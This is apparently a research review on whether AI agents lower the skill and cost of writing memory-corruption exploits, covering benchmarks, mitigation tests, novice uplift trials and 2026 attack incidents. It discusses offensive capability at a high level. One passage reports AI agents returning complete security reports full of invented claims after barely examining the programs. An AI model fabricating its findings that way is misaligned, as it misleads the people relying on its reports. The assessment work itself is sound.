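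In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write specific text to a specific file. That takes several function calls in a row, which an attacker would normally make using ROP. A shadow stack blocked ROP, and a sandbox blocked the obvious shortcut of starting a shell to write the file. Address randomisation, non-executable memory and control-flow integrity were also on, and Heelan had removed QuickJS's own functions for using files. GPT-5.2 still succeeded, using 50 million tokens in the three-hour run that cost about $50.

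QuickJS is much simpler than a browser's interpreter. Heelan adds that the agents didn't find a new general way to defeat any of the defences, but used known flaws and gaps, as human exploit developers usually do. GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario was new to Heelan, who couldn't find it written down but wouldn't be surprised if professionals already knew it. The agent clearly did more than repeat the standard technique, but some of what it did may have come from its training data.

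The experiment also doesn't show how much harder the shadow stack made the task. The hardest scenario took more time and tokens than the others, but it also had a sandbox, a stripped-down interpreter and a different goal. A cleaner test would switch only the shadow stack on and off. heise online's *AI and Security* praises Heelan for publishing the prompts and tools, which this test could reuse. At $50 a run, ten runs with the shadow stack and ten without would cost only about $1,000.

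### ExploitGym with its defences on

The ExploitGym results in the earlier sections came from targets with their mitigations switched off. Wang and colleagues then took every bug that a model had exploited and had the same model try it again with standard mitigations on. Most of the successes disappeared:

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
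| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four other models | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

These reruns did not rule out ROP, because Wang and colleagues did not add a shadow stack or control-flow integrity. The mitigations were address randomisation on all three kinds of target, stack canaries for ordinary programs, the sandbox inside V8, and a restriction on how much of the kernel an ordinary user can reach. The reruns therefore show how agents cope with common defences, most of which hide or check something.

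The mitigations reduced weaker models' success more. Mythos Preview exploited about 1.3 times as many bugs as GPT-5.5 with mitigations off and more than twice as many with them on. The kernel was an exception, since GPT-5.5 kept eight of its exploits there with mitigations on and Mythos Preview kept only three. A ranking based on targets without mitigations can therefore understate the best model's lead on targets with them.

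Payer argues in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* that agents make tedious mitigations useless, because they can keep improving an exploit on their own. The loss of 300 of the 369 successes in the reruns does not contradict this, because Carlini and colleagues class address randomisation as a hard barrier, not a tedious one.

The fall from 157 to 45 also overstates the effect of the defences, because some of it is chance. An agent that exploits a bug two times out of three will fail a third of its reruns even if nothing about the target changes. Let r be the probability that Mythos Preview would exploit one of its 157 bugs again with the defences still off. The share of its exploits that the defences left standing is then

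45 ÷ (157 × r).

If r is 1, the share is 29%. If r is two-thirds, only about 105 of the 157 would have succeeded again even without the defences, so the share rises to 43%. Rerunning the bugs with the defences off would have measured r.

The agents got no second try at bugs they had failed to exploit the first time, which biases the count in the other direction. They might have succeeded with a few of those, even with the defences on, so the number of ExploitGym bugs that Mythos Preview can exploit on defended targets could be somewhat higher than 45.

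Even so, the defences clearly stopped a lot of exploits, as standard hardening did in CyberBinGym.

### Android kernels as they ship

A newer study, *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026), used tougher defences. It tested whether an agent given a public fix for a Linux kernel bug could exploit that bug on Android, which uses a modified Linux kernel. All of Android's normal defences were on, including control-flow integrity. The exploit had to start from an ordinary app and gain full control of the system. The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, could access the web only for software packages, and got no advice on exploitation.

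The agent triggered 38 of 152 candidate bugs and exploited 17. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's time and $321. Including failures and the cost of choosing the bugs, the total was $1,692 per exploit. After the agent reworked the five least reliable exploits, 15 of the 17 succeeded at least eight times in ten on fresh virtual machines. The agent also tried to get nine of the exploits working on Google's Pixel phones and succeeded in 12 of 14 trials.

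This is stronger evidence than the QuickJS experiment that agents can cope with modern defences, because the target is software that people use. The agent's failures were also mostly due to its budget. Of the 21 bugs it triggered without producing a verified exploit, it reached its $1,250 limit on 16 and gave up on the other five because it could see no way forward.

The study also gives some evidence on whether the agent relied on remembered exploits. The agent succeeded with seven of the ten bugs that already had a published exploit and with ten of the other 28. Remembered exploits could explain the difference in success rate, but so could the fact that bugs with published exploits are certain to be exploitable, while some of the others may not be. With so few bugs, the difference could also be luck.

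The ten exploits for bugs without a published one are more informative, because the agent had no public exploit to reproduce and had to put the attack together itself. Shehada and Qian recognised most of the techniques it used as well known. They judged five to be new, meaning that they knew of no earlier description.

The agent also moved each of its 17 exploits to a newer version of the same kernel and to a neighbouring release, succeeding all 34 times. The median cost was about $12 for the newer version and $33 for the neighbouring release. The neighbouring release sometimes lacked a feature that an exploit depended on, so the agent had to find a replacement. One exploit cost $5 to move to the newer version but $292 to move to the neighbouring release. For another, the cost rose from $87 to $838 because the exploit needed a complete redesign.

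Some of that variation is noise. For one bug, the two target kernels turned out to be identical, yet the agent spent $12 on one and $33 on the other. A sixtyfold increase is much too large to be noise, so these cases give a rough estimate of what it costs to replace a lost technique, at least on bugs the agent has already exploited once. The agent found a replacement every time, for hundreds of dollars. A deliberate defence should cost more to get around, because its designers try to leave no replacement, whereas these features were missing for reasons unrelated to security.

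### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is a newer defence that Apple spent five years developing for its latest chips. It relies on memory tagging, in which the processor labels pieces of memory and stops a program that tries to access a piece using the wrong label. Because MIE can catch the invalid memory access itself, it can block many exploit techniques besides ROP.

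In May 2026, Calif announced what it believed was the first public exploit for the macOS kernel on a machine with MIE. One of its researchers found the two bugs the exploit relies on on April 25, and the team had it working by May 1. The exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. It changes only data, so ruling out ROP would not have stopped it.

Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and worked on the exploit throughout. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes, but that getting past MIE autonomously "can be tricky" and this step needed human expertise.

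Calif's researchers watched the model work, so their view deserves some weight. But the announcement describes a joint effort, with no separate attempt by Mythos Preview alone or by the team without AI, so it doesn't show whether the model would have failed without the experts or how long they would have taken without it. It does show that experts with a good model can get past a very strong defence in a week.

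In Calif's *MAD Bugs* series, exploiting Ladybird, a browser with few defences, took a few hours. Calif says a specialist team would need months to take over the same part of Chrome, and attributes the difference to eighteen years of added defences. The bugs also differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the ExploitGym results. AI has reduced the effort of writing exploits much more for weakly defended software than for well-defended software.

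### Experts under the same ban

A ban on ROP makes exploitation harder for people as well as agents, so it can separate memory from search only if experts face the same ban. Suppose that blocking ROP cuts an agent's success rate from A₀ to A₁ and the experts' from E₀ to E₁. The agent's relative loss is

R = (A₁ ÷ A₀) ÷ (E₁ ÷ E₀).

If the agent's success rate falls from 60% to 20% and the experts' from 90% to 30%, both succeed a third as often and R is 1. That result would show only that the task got harder without ROP. If the experts' rate falls only to 80%, R is about 0.38, which suggests that the agent depended on ROP much more than they did. Even that wouldn't prove that the agent can't invent anything, because experts also draw on memory, and those who have spent years on hardened targets may know more alternatives.

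Heelan didn't give the QuickJS scenarios to human experts, so R can't be calculated for GPT-5.2. Shehada and Qian's comparison with published exploits comes a little closer to a human baseline, since it shows that people had exploited three bugs on which the agent ran out of money. But those people chose which bugs to work on, and many of them were attacking ordinary Linux, where an exploit doesn't have to start from inside an Android app.

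Calif has set up something closer to a direct comparison. In July 2026, after Apple had fixed the two bugs, Calif invited people, AI agents and mixed teams to exploit them on a Mac with MIE fully on, in its *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*. Calif's own team had taken about five days to get from finding the bugs to finishing the exploit.

*Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an attempt by an agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The agent worked for 43 hours over five days but did not gain full control. It learned to write to the kernel's memory and, to a limited extent, to read it. It then spent two days trying to find one address, a step that depended partly on luck. According to the write-up, which the agent wrote itself, it was slow to accept that it had to keep trying. Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but told it when an approach was a dead end.

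Calif's team also took about five days, but under very different conditions. Its researchers had a real Mac and used Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Kimi K3. Suiche's agent attacked a virtual machine, where the information it needed leaked less often. Suiche doesn't list MIE among the virtual machine's defences, so the agent may have failed against a target that was easier in that respect. The result is evidence that an open-weight model could not yet do this job alone in August 2026. It is weak evidence about what a stronger model could do alone, and no evidence about experts working without AI.

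An attacker, even a beginner, benefits equally whether an agent remembers a technique or invents one. The difference matters more to people designing new defences, because an agent that relies on memory should struggle against a new defence until someone publishes a way past it. Calif says that once Mythos Preview has learned how to attack one kind of problem, it can attack almost any problem of that kind. If the same is true of defences, attackers may need an expert only once for each new defence. Suiche's agent made its attempt before Calif had presented its solution, so running the same agent again with Calif's technical report would be a good way to test this.

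## Whether AI lets less skilled people write exploits

Experts set up most of the tests described so far, and those tests measured the agents, not the people who might use them. An agent that can write exploits by itself ought to help people who can't, but only studies of people can show whether it does.

### Where beginners get stuck

Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues watched 37 beginners who could already program in C attempt simple memory-corruption exercises between April 2023 and April 2024 (*I’m trying to learn. . . and I’m shooting myself in the foot*). The beginners had an hour for each exercise, the program's source code, a sheet listing every command they would need, and a hint every ten minutes. The researchers switched off all the defences and left out ROP as too advanced. Even with this help, the beginners solved only 41% of the 51 exercises they attempted.

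They reached the last step in all but one attempt, and the obstacles there were mostly details. Thirty-three of the 37 didn't know how to give a program a memory address as input, and 24 forgot that the processor expects the bytes of an address in reverse order. Eight had a solution that worked on their own copy of the program but couldn't get it to work on the remote target. Earlier, many couldn't search the web for help because they didn't know what their bug was called.

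Twelve of the beginners used chatbots, with mixed success, but the study wasn't designed to measure whether this helped. Today's agents could probably have helped most of the beginners finish the exercises, since an agent that can exploit the Linux kernel would have no trouble with the order of bytes in an address. But real targets are far harder than these beginner exercises.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

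AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure uplift directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, which covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

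AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. This is decent evidence that a 2025 chatbot couldn't turn a novice into a capable attacker within the eight hours allowed. It doesn't show whether novices or more technical people benefit more, because tasks that nearly everyone fails can't reveal a difference between the groups.

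The easiest chain could separate them. There, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. The difference between the two gains is

(novices with AI − novices without) − (technical with AI − technical without) = 18 − 5 = 13 points.

A trial of 157 people is too small to measure a 13-point difference precisely, so this result does not establish skill-levelling, meaning that AI helps less skilled people more and so narrows the gap. The 13 points depend on four completion rates, each with its own error. If the trial had four equal groups of about 39 people and roughly half of each group finished, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −18 to +44 points. RAND's actual groups may have differed in size or completion rate.

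The technical participants may also have had less room to improve. If, for example, AI had raised the novices' completion rate from 30% to 48% and the technical participants' from 90% to 95%, the gains would be 18 and 5 points, as in the trial, but the odds of success would have roughly doubled for both groups. Whether that counts as levelling depends on whether the gains are measured in percentage points or in odds. Aguirre and colleagues say only that the larger gain for novices "may be indicative" of levelling.

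The completion times have a similar problem. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. The times also exclude everyone who didn't finish. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, then the finishers with AI and those without it differed in skill, and comparing their times doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

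AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and attribute it to some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. This result fits what Mattei and colleagues saw, since a chatbot can tell a beginner what to search for. But an attacker who completes only the first few steps may have gained nothing.

Refusals probably made AI somewhat less helpful. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker could avoid refusals by running an open-weight model without safeguards, though in 2025 that usually meant using a weaker model.

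### The same challenges with agents

The chatbots were out of date by the time the results were published. In a June 2026 follow-up, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the model fees came to less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only to work around hung processes.

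RAND concludes that people with no security expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. That is probably right, because a prompt that contains no expertise should work about as well whoever types it. But RAND inferred this from tests of lightly supervised agents and did not test novices using them. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and that the target was working. They could also tell when a process had hung, whereas a novice might have waited for hours or given up. One model also built on progress that a different model had already made on a target, so at least one solution may not have been found from scratch.

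Neither of RAND's summaries mentions memory corruption, although the tasks on operating systems and vulnerabilities could have included some. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 exploited only 15 of the 898 memory-corruption bugs, even with mitigations off. RAND's challenges were therefore much easier for the model than a typical real bug, even allowing for the ExploitGym bugs that nobody could exploit. A novice who completed all of RAND's tasks with Opus 4.6 might still have had little chance of exploiting the Linux kernel.

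Stronger models improve those odds, since Mythos Preview exploited ten times as many of the same bugs. But no trial has tested novices using such a model. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), an undergraduate with no hacking experience used an agent framework on tasks from a national hacking competition, and tried many strategies in quick succession. This was a case study of one student, so it can't show how the average novice would do, or how this student would have done without AI.

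### Levelling or amplifying

AI could instead amplify skill by helping experts more than novices, though the barrier would still fall if enough novices gained too.

The clearest evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 experts and 24 novices on the same two programs, each under 500 lines long. Each person worked on one program, picked at random, with AI and on the other without it. The AI was a set of chat models, such as GPT-4o, built into a standard reverse-engineering tool. Participants then described how an attacker could get at a secret, and two researchers scored each description from 0 to 8.

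The researchers divided each score by the minutes taken. With AI, the novices' average rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (98% before rounding) and was no longer distinguishable from the experts' average, which barely improved.

This measure depends on speed as well as understanding. Someone who scores 3 in 40 minutes does better on it than someone who scores 5 in 75 minutes, but an attacker who only partly understands a program may be unable to attack it. The novices' results also varied more widely than the average suggests. When Basque and colleagues ranked people by their results with AI, five of the top ten were novices, but so were nine of the bottom ten. The novices had an average of two years' experience, compared with six for the experts, so they weren't complete beginners.

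Participants in the experiment only had to describe an attack, and the weaknesses in the two programs were things like a guessable password and a command that could read other users' files, so nobody had to write a memory-corruption exploit. Memory corruption came up mainly as a false alarm. Three people using AI reported a nonexistent buffer overflow because it was in the model's output, and they spent more than three times the average time on the code where it was supposed to be.

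The paper found misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 descriptions, and half of those came from people working without AI. This doesn't support EURECOM, a French research centre that took part, which says in its own summary that AI suggestions led people astray in about 20% of sessions.

In October 2026 some of the same researchers gave the two programs to AI agents working alone. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, found that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 understood the programs about as well as the ten best humans. The agents took about 11 minutes, compared with 47 to 75 for the humans. If the agent does all the work, a novice and an expert should get the same answer from it, which would erase the expert's advantage. However, the study did not test novices using the agents, and the programs were small.

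Another experiment, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found signs that AI helps novices. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight attack tasks chosen to be within a novice's reach. Those who had code written by mid-2025 models got an average of 0.88 steps further than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A task-by-task comparison also found an advantage for the group with AI-written code, but it wasn't statistically significant.

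Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of their gap to the top performers. Some of this could be luck, since a person who ranks low because of one bad attempt will usually do better on the next, with or without AI. The study also compared weaker novices with stronger ones, so it provides little evidence about experts.

A hacking competition in November 2025 produced evidence for both levelling and amplifying. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, across 36 challenges:

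| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to others | Speed, AI teams relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

AI teams' advantage in solving challenges shrank towards the top of the rankings, while their advantage in speed grew. Both trends could be real, because the best teams without AI could already solve most of the challenges (one solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32). That left more room for AI to improve their speed than their capability.

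But the table doesn't show how much AI helped people of different skill, because Hack The Box ranked the teams by how they did in this competition. A team of beginners with an excellent agent would count as elite. The teams also chose whether to use AI, and those that set up an agent may have been more motivated. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the other teams solved 16%, a ratio of only 1.7. Much of the headline ratio of 3.2 therefore seems to come from teams that solved nothing.

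These studies suggest that AI is more likely to narrow the gap between novices and experts than to widen it on tasks that an agent or chatbot can mostly do for its user. On tasks where the agent gets stuck, AI could help experts more, because they can get it past obstacles that novices can't. Agents often get stuck on hard memory-corruption bugs, as one did for two days on a single obstacle in the Linux kernel.

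### What the operator still has to do

Even when the agent writes the whole exploit, someone has to choose a target, set up a copy to test on, and tell whether the exploit works. Otto, the CyberScoop reporter who found a flaw in a WordPress plugin in November 2026, did the equivalent of all three without knowing how to code.

Google's Gemini helped choose the target by suggesting WordPress plugins, especially ones that handle files. Otto picked one with more than 40,000 active installations. But as a cybersecurity reporter, he already knew to avoid both abandoned, unused software and heavily scrutinised software like Linux. Someone without that knowledge might have wasted the six hours on either.

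Agents have been worse at choosing where to look than at the work that follows. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, models from 2025 did well when researchers gave them a specific target and less well when they had a broad area to search. SC Media reports that one agent in this test worked for an hour, using its tools about 500 times, and found nothing. A human analyst took about five minutes to find a way in, through an exposed control panel that still had its default password. Newer models may well have improved at this.

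An attacker using N-days needs less judgement to pick a target, because a vendor's advisory names the vulnerable software. Within a single program, the model can also make many of the choices about where to look. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then started with the highest-rated files. They told the model little more than to find a vulnerability. But an attacker still has to decide which program to attack, and that depends on what the attacker wants and what the victim runs.

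Setting up the test copy was easy for Otto, who installed the plugin and followed the AI's instructions, treating unfamiliar terms "like directions on a map". A memory-corruption target usually takes more work to set up, as Calif's researcher found with the FreeBSD test machine. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview in an environment that already contained the program and its source code. If the Anthropic engineers who got an exploit overnight used the same environment, they didn't have to set up the target, which a beginner elsewhere would have to do or delegate to the agent.

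False successes are easier to recognise with memory-corruption bugs than with many other bugs, because a standard tool can detect the invalid memory access automatically. Anthropic used such a tool on 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, and all of them were real. Otto's find was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into making a change the administrator didn't intend. Otto sent it to an outside organisation, which confirmed it within 24 hours, but a criminal could hardly do the same.

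A real bug may still be hard to exploit, however. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes where they don't belong and crash the program. They think it would be hard to turn into an exploit, but a beginner who saw the crash might think the exploit was nearly finished. The operator also has to notice if an exploit, like the one Praetorian's agent tried to build, relies on access that an attacker wouldn't have.

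How much of this judgement the operator needs depends partly on the model. Seventeen of the agent runs in Doria and colleagues' main test scored zero. In about 70% of those, the agent barely looked at the program but still returned a complete report full of invented claims. All of these came from open-weight models, though the strongest models, including the open-weight Kimi K3, scored close to full marks. A beginner might have believed the invented reports, which an expert would have spotted quickly. The large number of false AI-generated reports sent to projects like curl suggests that many people do believe them.

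Otto's success is therefore good evidence that AI can guide someone through unfamiliar technical work, but weak evidence that it can help them exploit memory-corruption bugs. The plugin flaw didn't require building a primitive or getting past address randomisation, and the reporter found and tested the flaw but didn't break into a protected system. This is also a single success, and reporters who find nothing after six hours are less likely to write about the attempt.

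## Whether the change shows in real attacks

If agents have made memory-corruption exploits easier to write, attackers should by now be using exploits they couldn't have written before. An incident is good evidence of this only if the attacker exploited a memory-corruption bug and AI helped write the exploit, not just launch it. Security companies reported many AI-assisted attacks in 2026, but most fail at least one of these conditions. It also matters how skilled the attacker was and how investigators learned these details, since they rarely see an attacker at work.

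### Exploits for web software

In the February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report on how attackers use AI, Google Threat Intelligence Group said AI had made attackers more productive in late 2025 at reconnaissance, malware development and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Google did not list exploit development.

By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor login, the extra check after a password, on a popular web-based tool for managing computers. Several prominent criminal groups had planned to use it on many targets at once, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the exploit first.

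The bug was a developer's mistaken assumption about what the program could trust, not memory corruption, and an attacker still needed a valid username and password to exploit it. Google's analysts add that language models are good at spotting this kind of mistake, which fuzzers tend to miss because it doesn't crash the program.

Google has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the script. It inferred the use of AI from the script's textbook layout, many explanatory comments and made-up severity score. The score is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

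The May edition also describes state-backed groups whose work is closer to memory corruption. One group, UNC2814, used Gemini to look for ways into TP-Link routers, whose software is largely written in C. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google's analysts think such a large collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. In both cases, AI seems to have helped people who were already skilled get more done, rather than lowering the skill needed.

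In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a more automated system, which it called exploit_agent. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, drafted an exploit for the flaw the patch had fixed, and launched it without waiting for a person (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system like this.

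Google found exploit_agent on a server that the attacker had left exposed, so there is much less doubt about what the AI was for. The server also held password-guessing scripts and data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French websites. Some of that data could therefore have been stolen using guessed passwords rather than the AI's exploits. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) names only one target, a WordPress plugin, which is written in a language that manages memory for the programmer.

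It is hard to tell how skilled the operator was. Somebody had to connect the models and set up the server, which takes some competence, but leaving the server open to strangers was careless. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, calls the attackers Russian-speaking, and some configuration files contain Russian. According to Faisal, Google names no group or country.

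The largest campaign was against PaperCut, a program that companies use to manage printing. GreyNoise, which runs decoy machines to attract attacks, reports in *Agents Gone Wild* that on August 31 an attacker used AI to "develop, test, and use exploits" for two newly disclosed flaws. It counted 440 compromised servers in 48 countries. The campaign breached 395 organizations (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*). Eleven of them were breached within 26 seconds.

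Neither PaperCut flaw was memory corruption. One let an attacker skip the login, and the other let them make the program load code it shouldn't. The attacker also already had experience. GreyNoise had been seeing attacks on firewalls and other network equipment from the same address since early July, and the attacker built a private copy of a company network to practise on before the campaign. Hunt.io's *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit* (2026) describes written instructions for AI agents in directories that a PaperCut attacker, possibly a different one, had left open.

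Riley reports that security researchers used language models to build working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure. But attackers had already exploited the flaws as zero-days, before there was a disclosure for AI to work from.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and the program that runs it is written in C. On October 21, PHP's developers fixed two memory-corruption flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let anyone on the internet run code on a server. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes one as corruption that occurs when PHP runs out of memory and the other as a use-after-free. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) credits AI with discovering them.

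Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before their disclosure (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*), but couldn't tell whether it would have worked on a real system (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts*). The attempt might do no more than trigger the flaws. It also isn't known whether the attacker used AI.

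A better case came on October 25, when an attacker took full control of 25 servers by combining the PHP flaws with a known flaw in the Linux kernel. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports the findings of the Israeli security company Dream, which suspects a group linked to China. The attacker found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them to 240 with a suitable version of PHP in four countries, and got into about a tenth of those. The exploit differed from all the public ones, and its developer had apparently built it separately and adapted it to this make of firewall.

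This is the strongest evidence so far that AI has helped someone exploit a memory-corruption bug in a real attack, though it is circumstantial. The attacker's machines had Claude Code installed, along with an AI hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. Nearly 40 scripts also shared a structure and commenting style typical of AI. But the operation needed scripts for scanning, sorting and logging as well as the exploit, and AI could have written just those scripts while a person wrote the exploit. The attacker is suspected to be a state-linked group and had its own test lab, so it probably had people with the skill to do that.

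| Incident | Memory corruption? | What AI did | Operator | How AI use is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor bypass (Google, May) | No | Probably helped find and exploit the flaw | Established criminals | Style of the script |
| exploit_agent (Google, November) | No known case | Wrote and launched exploits | Unknown | The attacker's exposed server |
| PaperCut (GreyNoise, August) | No | Helped write, test and launch exploits | Active for at least two months | Tracking of the attacker's server |
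| Early PHP attempt (Amazon, October) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Not established |
| PHP attack on firewalls (Dream, October) | Yes | Wrote scripts, perhaps the exploit | Suspected state-linked group | Installed tools and style of the scripts |

None of these incidents involves a beginner exploiting a memory-corruption bug with AI.

Many attackers also tried to exploit the PHP flaws and failed. By October 28, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses. Only two attempts ran commands on one of GreyNoise's vulnerable decoys, both from the same address. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) similarly describes attackers as having "limited success".

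Two in 209,276 is not a success rate, because many of the attempts may have hit decoys that weren't vulnerable, and some attackers may only have been checking for the flaw. Still, the PHP and PaperCut attacks went very differently, even though both products face the internet and attackers could get good AI models in both cases. Within four days of disclosure, one attacker was breaking into hundreds of organisations through PaperCut's web flaws, while a week after the PHP fix, GreyNoise had seen a working exploit from only one address. The most likely explanation is that a web flaw usually works the same way on every copy of a program, whereas a memory-corruption exploit depends on details such as the PHP version and memory limit. The firewall attacker dealt with this by choosing nearly identical targets.

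### How soon attacks follow disclosure

Security companies often measure the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first exploitation. If AI speeds up exploit writing, this time should shrink. The PHP flaws show how much the answer depends on what counts as exploitation:

| Event | Time from the fix |
|---|---|
| Amazon records an attempt | 4 days before |
| OffSeq records an attempt | about 16 hours before |
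| Dream observes the attack on firewalls | 4 days after |
| GreyNoise confirms a success on a decoy | about 6½ days after |

Attackers were four days early if attempts count, but if only confirmed successes count, defenders had at least four days to install the fix. OffSeq's decoys couldn't be exploited, so they recorded what attackers sent but not whether it would have worked. Details of the flaws had also leaked before the fix came out, which could explain some of the early attempts without any help from AI.

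Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Google figures reported by Faisal, attackers exploited an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. These totals include every kind of bug, so the rise could come entirely from web flaws.

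August also accounts for much of the rise. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the total was 88, which leaves 66 for the other seven months, or 9.4 a month. An increase from 8 to 9.4 could easily be chance. The 22 in August are much harder to dismiss as chance, but they could reflect one busy group or a few unusually attractive targets.

### Other explanations for the increase

AI could raise the number of exploited vulnerabilities without making any of them easier to exploit. If D is the number of vulnerabilities disclosed and s is the share that attackers exploit, the number exploited is

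E = D × s.

Faisal reports that disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. If both doubled exactly, s did not change, and attackers had twice as many bugs to choose from. That would fit the evidence that AI has become good at finding bugs. But exploitation may still have become easier. The extra bugs could have been harder to exploit or less useful to attackers, in which case s would have fallen without AI's help.

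Better detection can also make attackers look faster. On September 24, someone tried to use a zero-day against Citrix networking equipment, and GreyNoise's decoys flagged the attempt within seconds, before anyone had disclosed the flaw. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* explains that the system identified the behaviour as malicious without a rule for that bug. Without such a system, the first recorded exploitation might have come days or weeks later, even though the attacker had done the same thing.

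Comparing recent bugs with older ones can also mislead, because attackers may not yet have exploited some of the recent ones. Suppose that attackers exploit half of a group of bugs five days after disclosure and the other half after 100. An analyst who checks after a month sees only the first half and reports an average of five days, but the average for the whole group is 52.5. Bugs from late 2026 will therefore look as if attackers exploited them faster than bugs from 2024, unless the analyst tracks both groups for the same length of time after disclosure.

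Companies that report AI attacks often sell protection against them. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces the shift to autonomous attacks and advertises Google's own defence product on the same page. The incidents can still be real, but an attack involving AI is more likely to get a press release than one without it.

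Selective reporting can also hide AI use. An attacker who deletes the model's comments and keeps the server closed may leave no sign that AI was involved. Investigators learned about exploit_agent because its operator was careless, so the public record probably overrepresents careless attackers. A skilled intelligence agency could be using AI to write browser exploits every week without appearing in any of these reports.

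### Prices and payouts

Exploit prices could show a change that doesn't appear in incident reports, since buyers pay whether or not anyone is caught. If AI makes exploits cheaper to produce, more people should offer them and prices should fall, as Mathias Payer predicts. But new mitigations make exploits scarcer and push prices up, so prices could stay steady even if both effects were large. Published prices are also often brokers' offers rather than what sellers received.

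Rewards from software makers are easier to interpret because the rules are public. Google's $10,000 reward for a V8 exploit is about seven times what Mythos Preview cost in model fees per bug exploited in ExploitBench. If that margin held outside the benchmark, people with access to such a model should keep claiming rewards until the suitable bugs run out or Google lowers the payment. A lower payment alone would be ambiguous, because Google might also cut it to save money or discourage bad submissions. More valid claims at the same payment would be better evidence that exploits had become cheaper. If many came from people who had never written an exploit, that would suggest the skill required had fallen too.

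### Whether exploit writing was the bottleneck

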